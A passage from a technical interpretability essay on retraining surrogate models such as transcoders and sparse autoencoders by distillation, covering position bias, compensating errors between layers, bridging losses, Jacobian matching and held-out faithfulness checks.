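With either choice, a shortcut in computing the loss can ruin training. When Xing and colleagues computed KL from teacher to student using only the teacher's most probable tokens, average accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 41% to 1%, which they attribute to the bias from ignoring the rest of the vocabulary. Another common shortcut uses only the sampled token's log-ratio, which becomes extremely large when the teacher gives that token a probability near zero. Computing the loss over the full distributions avoids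 both problems.

### Early tokens and unfamiliar contexts

Most of the benefit may come from the beginning of each text. In *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student trained on only the first 30% of each of its answers did about as well as one trained on the full answers. A student trained on only the last 30% barely learned anything. The paper attributes this to worse guidance late in the answer, where the student's text has drifted from what the teacher would write. It proposes weights that fall from 1 to 0 as disagreement accumulates over the text. On one benchmark, these weights raised accuracy by 6.9 points after ten training steps, but by only 1.7 points at the end of training.

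*Meet Students Where They Are* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the decline in teachers' guidance by having them finish students' answers. Qwen3-4B solved 61% of problems from scratch, 29% when continuing from the first half of a student's answer, and 22% when continuing from the first 90%. A second teacher's solve rate fell less, from 47% to 37% at the halfway point. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, they didn't test the teachers on the teachers' own half-finished answers, so the drop may partly reflect longer contexts or harder continuations. They then trained the teachers to recover from students' text, and students taught by these teachers scored 0.8 to 3.8 points higher.

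That solution isn't available for a surrogate, because changing the original model would change what we are trying to explain. It also isn't needed in the same way, because the surrogate's goal is to match the original. If the original fails to solve a problem after the surrogate has written a muddled first half, its prediction is still the correct label. Such labels are mostly a waste of effort, though, since a better surrogate would rarely reach those contexts.

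Shorter texts therefore seem a good use of a limited token budget. If we cut each text to 150 tokens, the same 5 million tokens would cover about 33,000 texts instead of 10,000. We should still keep some long texts, because SAEs can also fail at positions beyond their training length, and training on early tokens can't correct that.

### The same behaviour by other means

The main danger of retraining is that the surrogate learns to write like the original model while computing its text differently. This risk comes from training on the original model's output, not from using contexts the surrogate produces, but training on that output is also the most direct way to reduce drift.

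In the two-layer example, each transcoder's output was 0.1 too high, and the final activation was 0.5 too high. Training on the output can remove the final error by lowering the second transcoder's output by 0.5. The surrogate's final activation is then correct, but the first transcoder's output is still 0.1 too high, and the second's is 0.4 too low whenever its input is correct. An attribution graph would show the second transcoder doing something the original MLP doesn't do.

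Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, found a real case in GPT-2 small. They trained SAEs for one layer in three ways, and compared three that raised the model's loss by similar amounts:

| Training target | Active features per token | Increase in loss | Error in later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The layer's activation | 69.4 | 0.145 | Low |
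| The output distribution | 27.5 | 0.144 | Much higher |
| The output and all later activations | 36.8 | 0.125 | Close to the first SAE's |

The SAE trained only to match the original model's output needed the fewest features, but it made the later layers' activations differ from the original's. Its features also changed with the random seed, which casts doubt on whether they describe the original model. Bushnaq and colleagues' transcoders raise the same concern, because they learned to rely on one another's errors.

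Adding the later activations to the loss repaired most of the damage and reduced sparsity only slightly. Braun and colleagues also defend output training in principle against the objection that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They reply that an explanation should account for as much of the network's performance as possible. This is a reasonable argument for including the output in the loss, but their own results show that it doesn't justify using the output alone.

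Matching activations at every layer limits how far the surrogate's mechanisms can diverge from the original's. Olah compares this to sorting algorithms, where two programs that must have the same memory contents after every step probably use the same algorithm. But if each transcoder receives altered inputs, it can still learn to compensate for earlier errors. In the two-layer example, matching the original's activation after the second layer also trains the second transcoder to be 0.4 too low.

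Hu and colleagues' bridging losses can detect this kind of compensation. Combining the original's first layer with the surrogate's second gives a result that is 0.4 too low, which reveals the error in the second transcoder. Combining the surrogate's first layer with the original's second gives a result that is 0.4 too high, which reveals the error in the first. Penalising both mixtures pushes each transcoder back towards copying its own MLP.

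Hu and colleagues' adapters passed a test of this kind. Replacing only the first few layers, the last few or a single one always gave a lower KL than replacing all of them, and the KL fell steadily as fewer layers were replaced. Later adapters therefore didn't seem to depend on earlier errors. This is the best evidence that a surrogate trained on outputs can still have a faithful mechanism, although the adapters only had to model a difference between two MLPs, and they were trained on fixed text.

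Olah suggests another safeguard, which is to match the transcoder's Jacobian to the MLP's. Computing both matrices in full would be far too expensive, but comparing their effect on random vectors $v$ is cheap:

$$\mathbb{E}_v\,\big\|J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{TC}}\,v\big\|^2$$

In his toy experiment, this penalty largely removed the feature that the transcoder had devoted to a single repeated data point. He found that such features appear when training combines repeated data with pressure towards sparsity. On-policy text could easily supply the repeated data, because a surrogate that loops produces nearly the same context thousands of times, which is another reason to remove loops before training.

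Once a check is added to the loss, it is no longer an independent test, so some checks should stay out of training. The bridging losses, for example, cover only mixtures that switch from one model to the other once. A 28-layer model has about 268 million possible combinations of original and replaced layers, and a random sample of these makes a good held-out test.

| Check kept out of training | Sign of failure |
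|---|---|
| Give each replacement the original's exact activations | Its error rises while KL on the surrogate's own text falls |
| Replace random subsets of layers | Some subsets do worse than replacing every layer |
| Remove the same features from the surrogate and the original | The effects match less well than before retraining |
| Score task accuracy | The surrogate does better than the original |
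| Count repetitive texts | KL falls while repetition rises |

Researchers should also run these checks before retraining, because many surrogates will already fail some of them. If retraining improves the text but worsens the results with exact activations or subsets of layers, the new surrogate may match the original's behaviour more closely but reflect its computation less accurately. Researchers should then build attribution graphs from the earlier version, or from a new one trained with more weight on copying each MLP.
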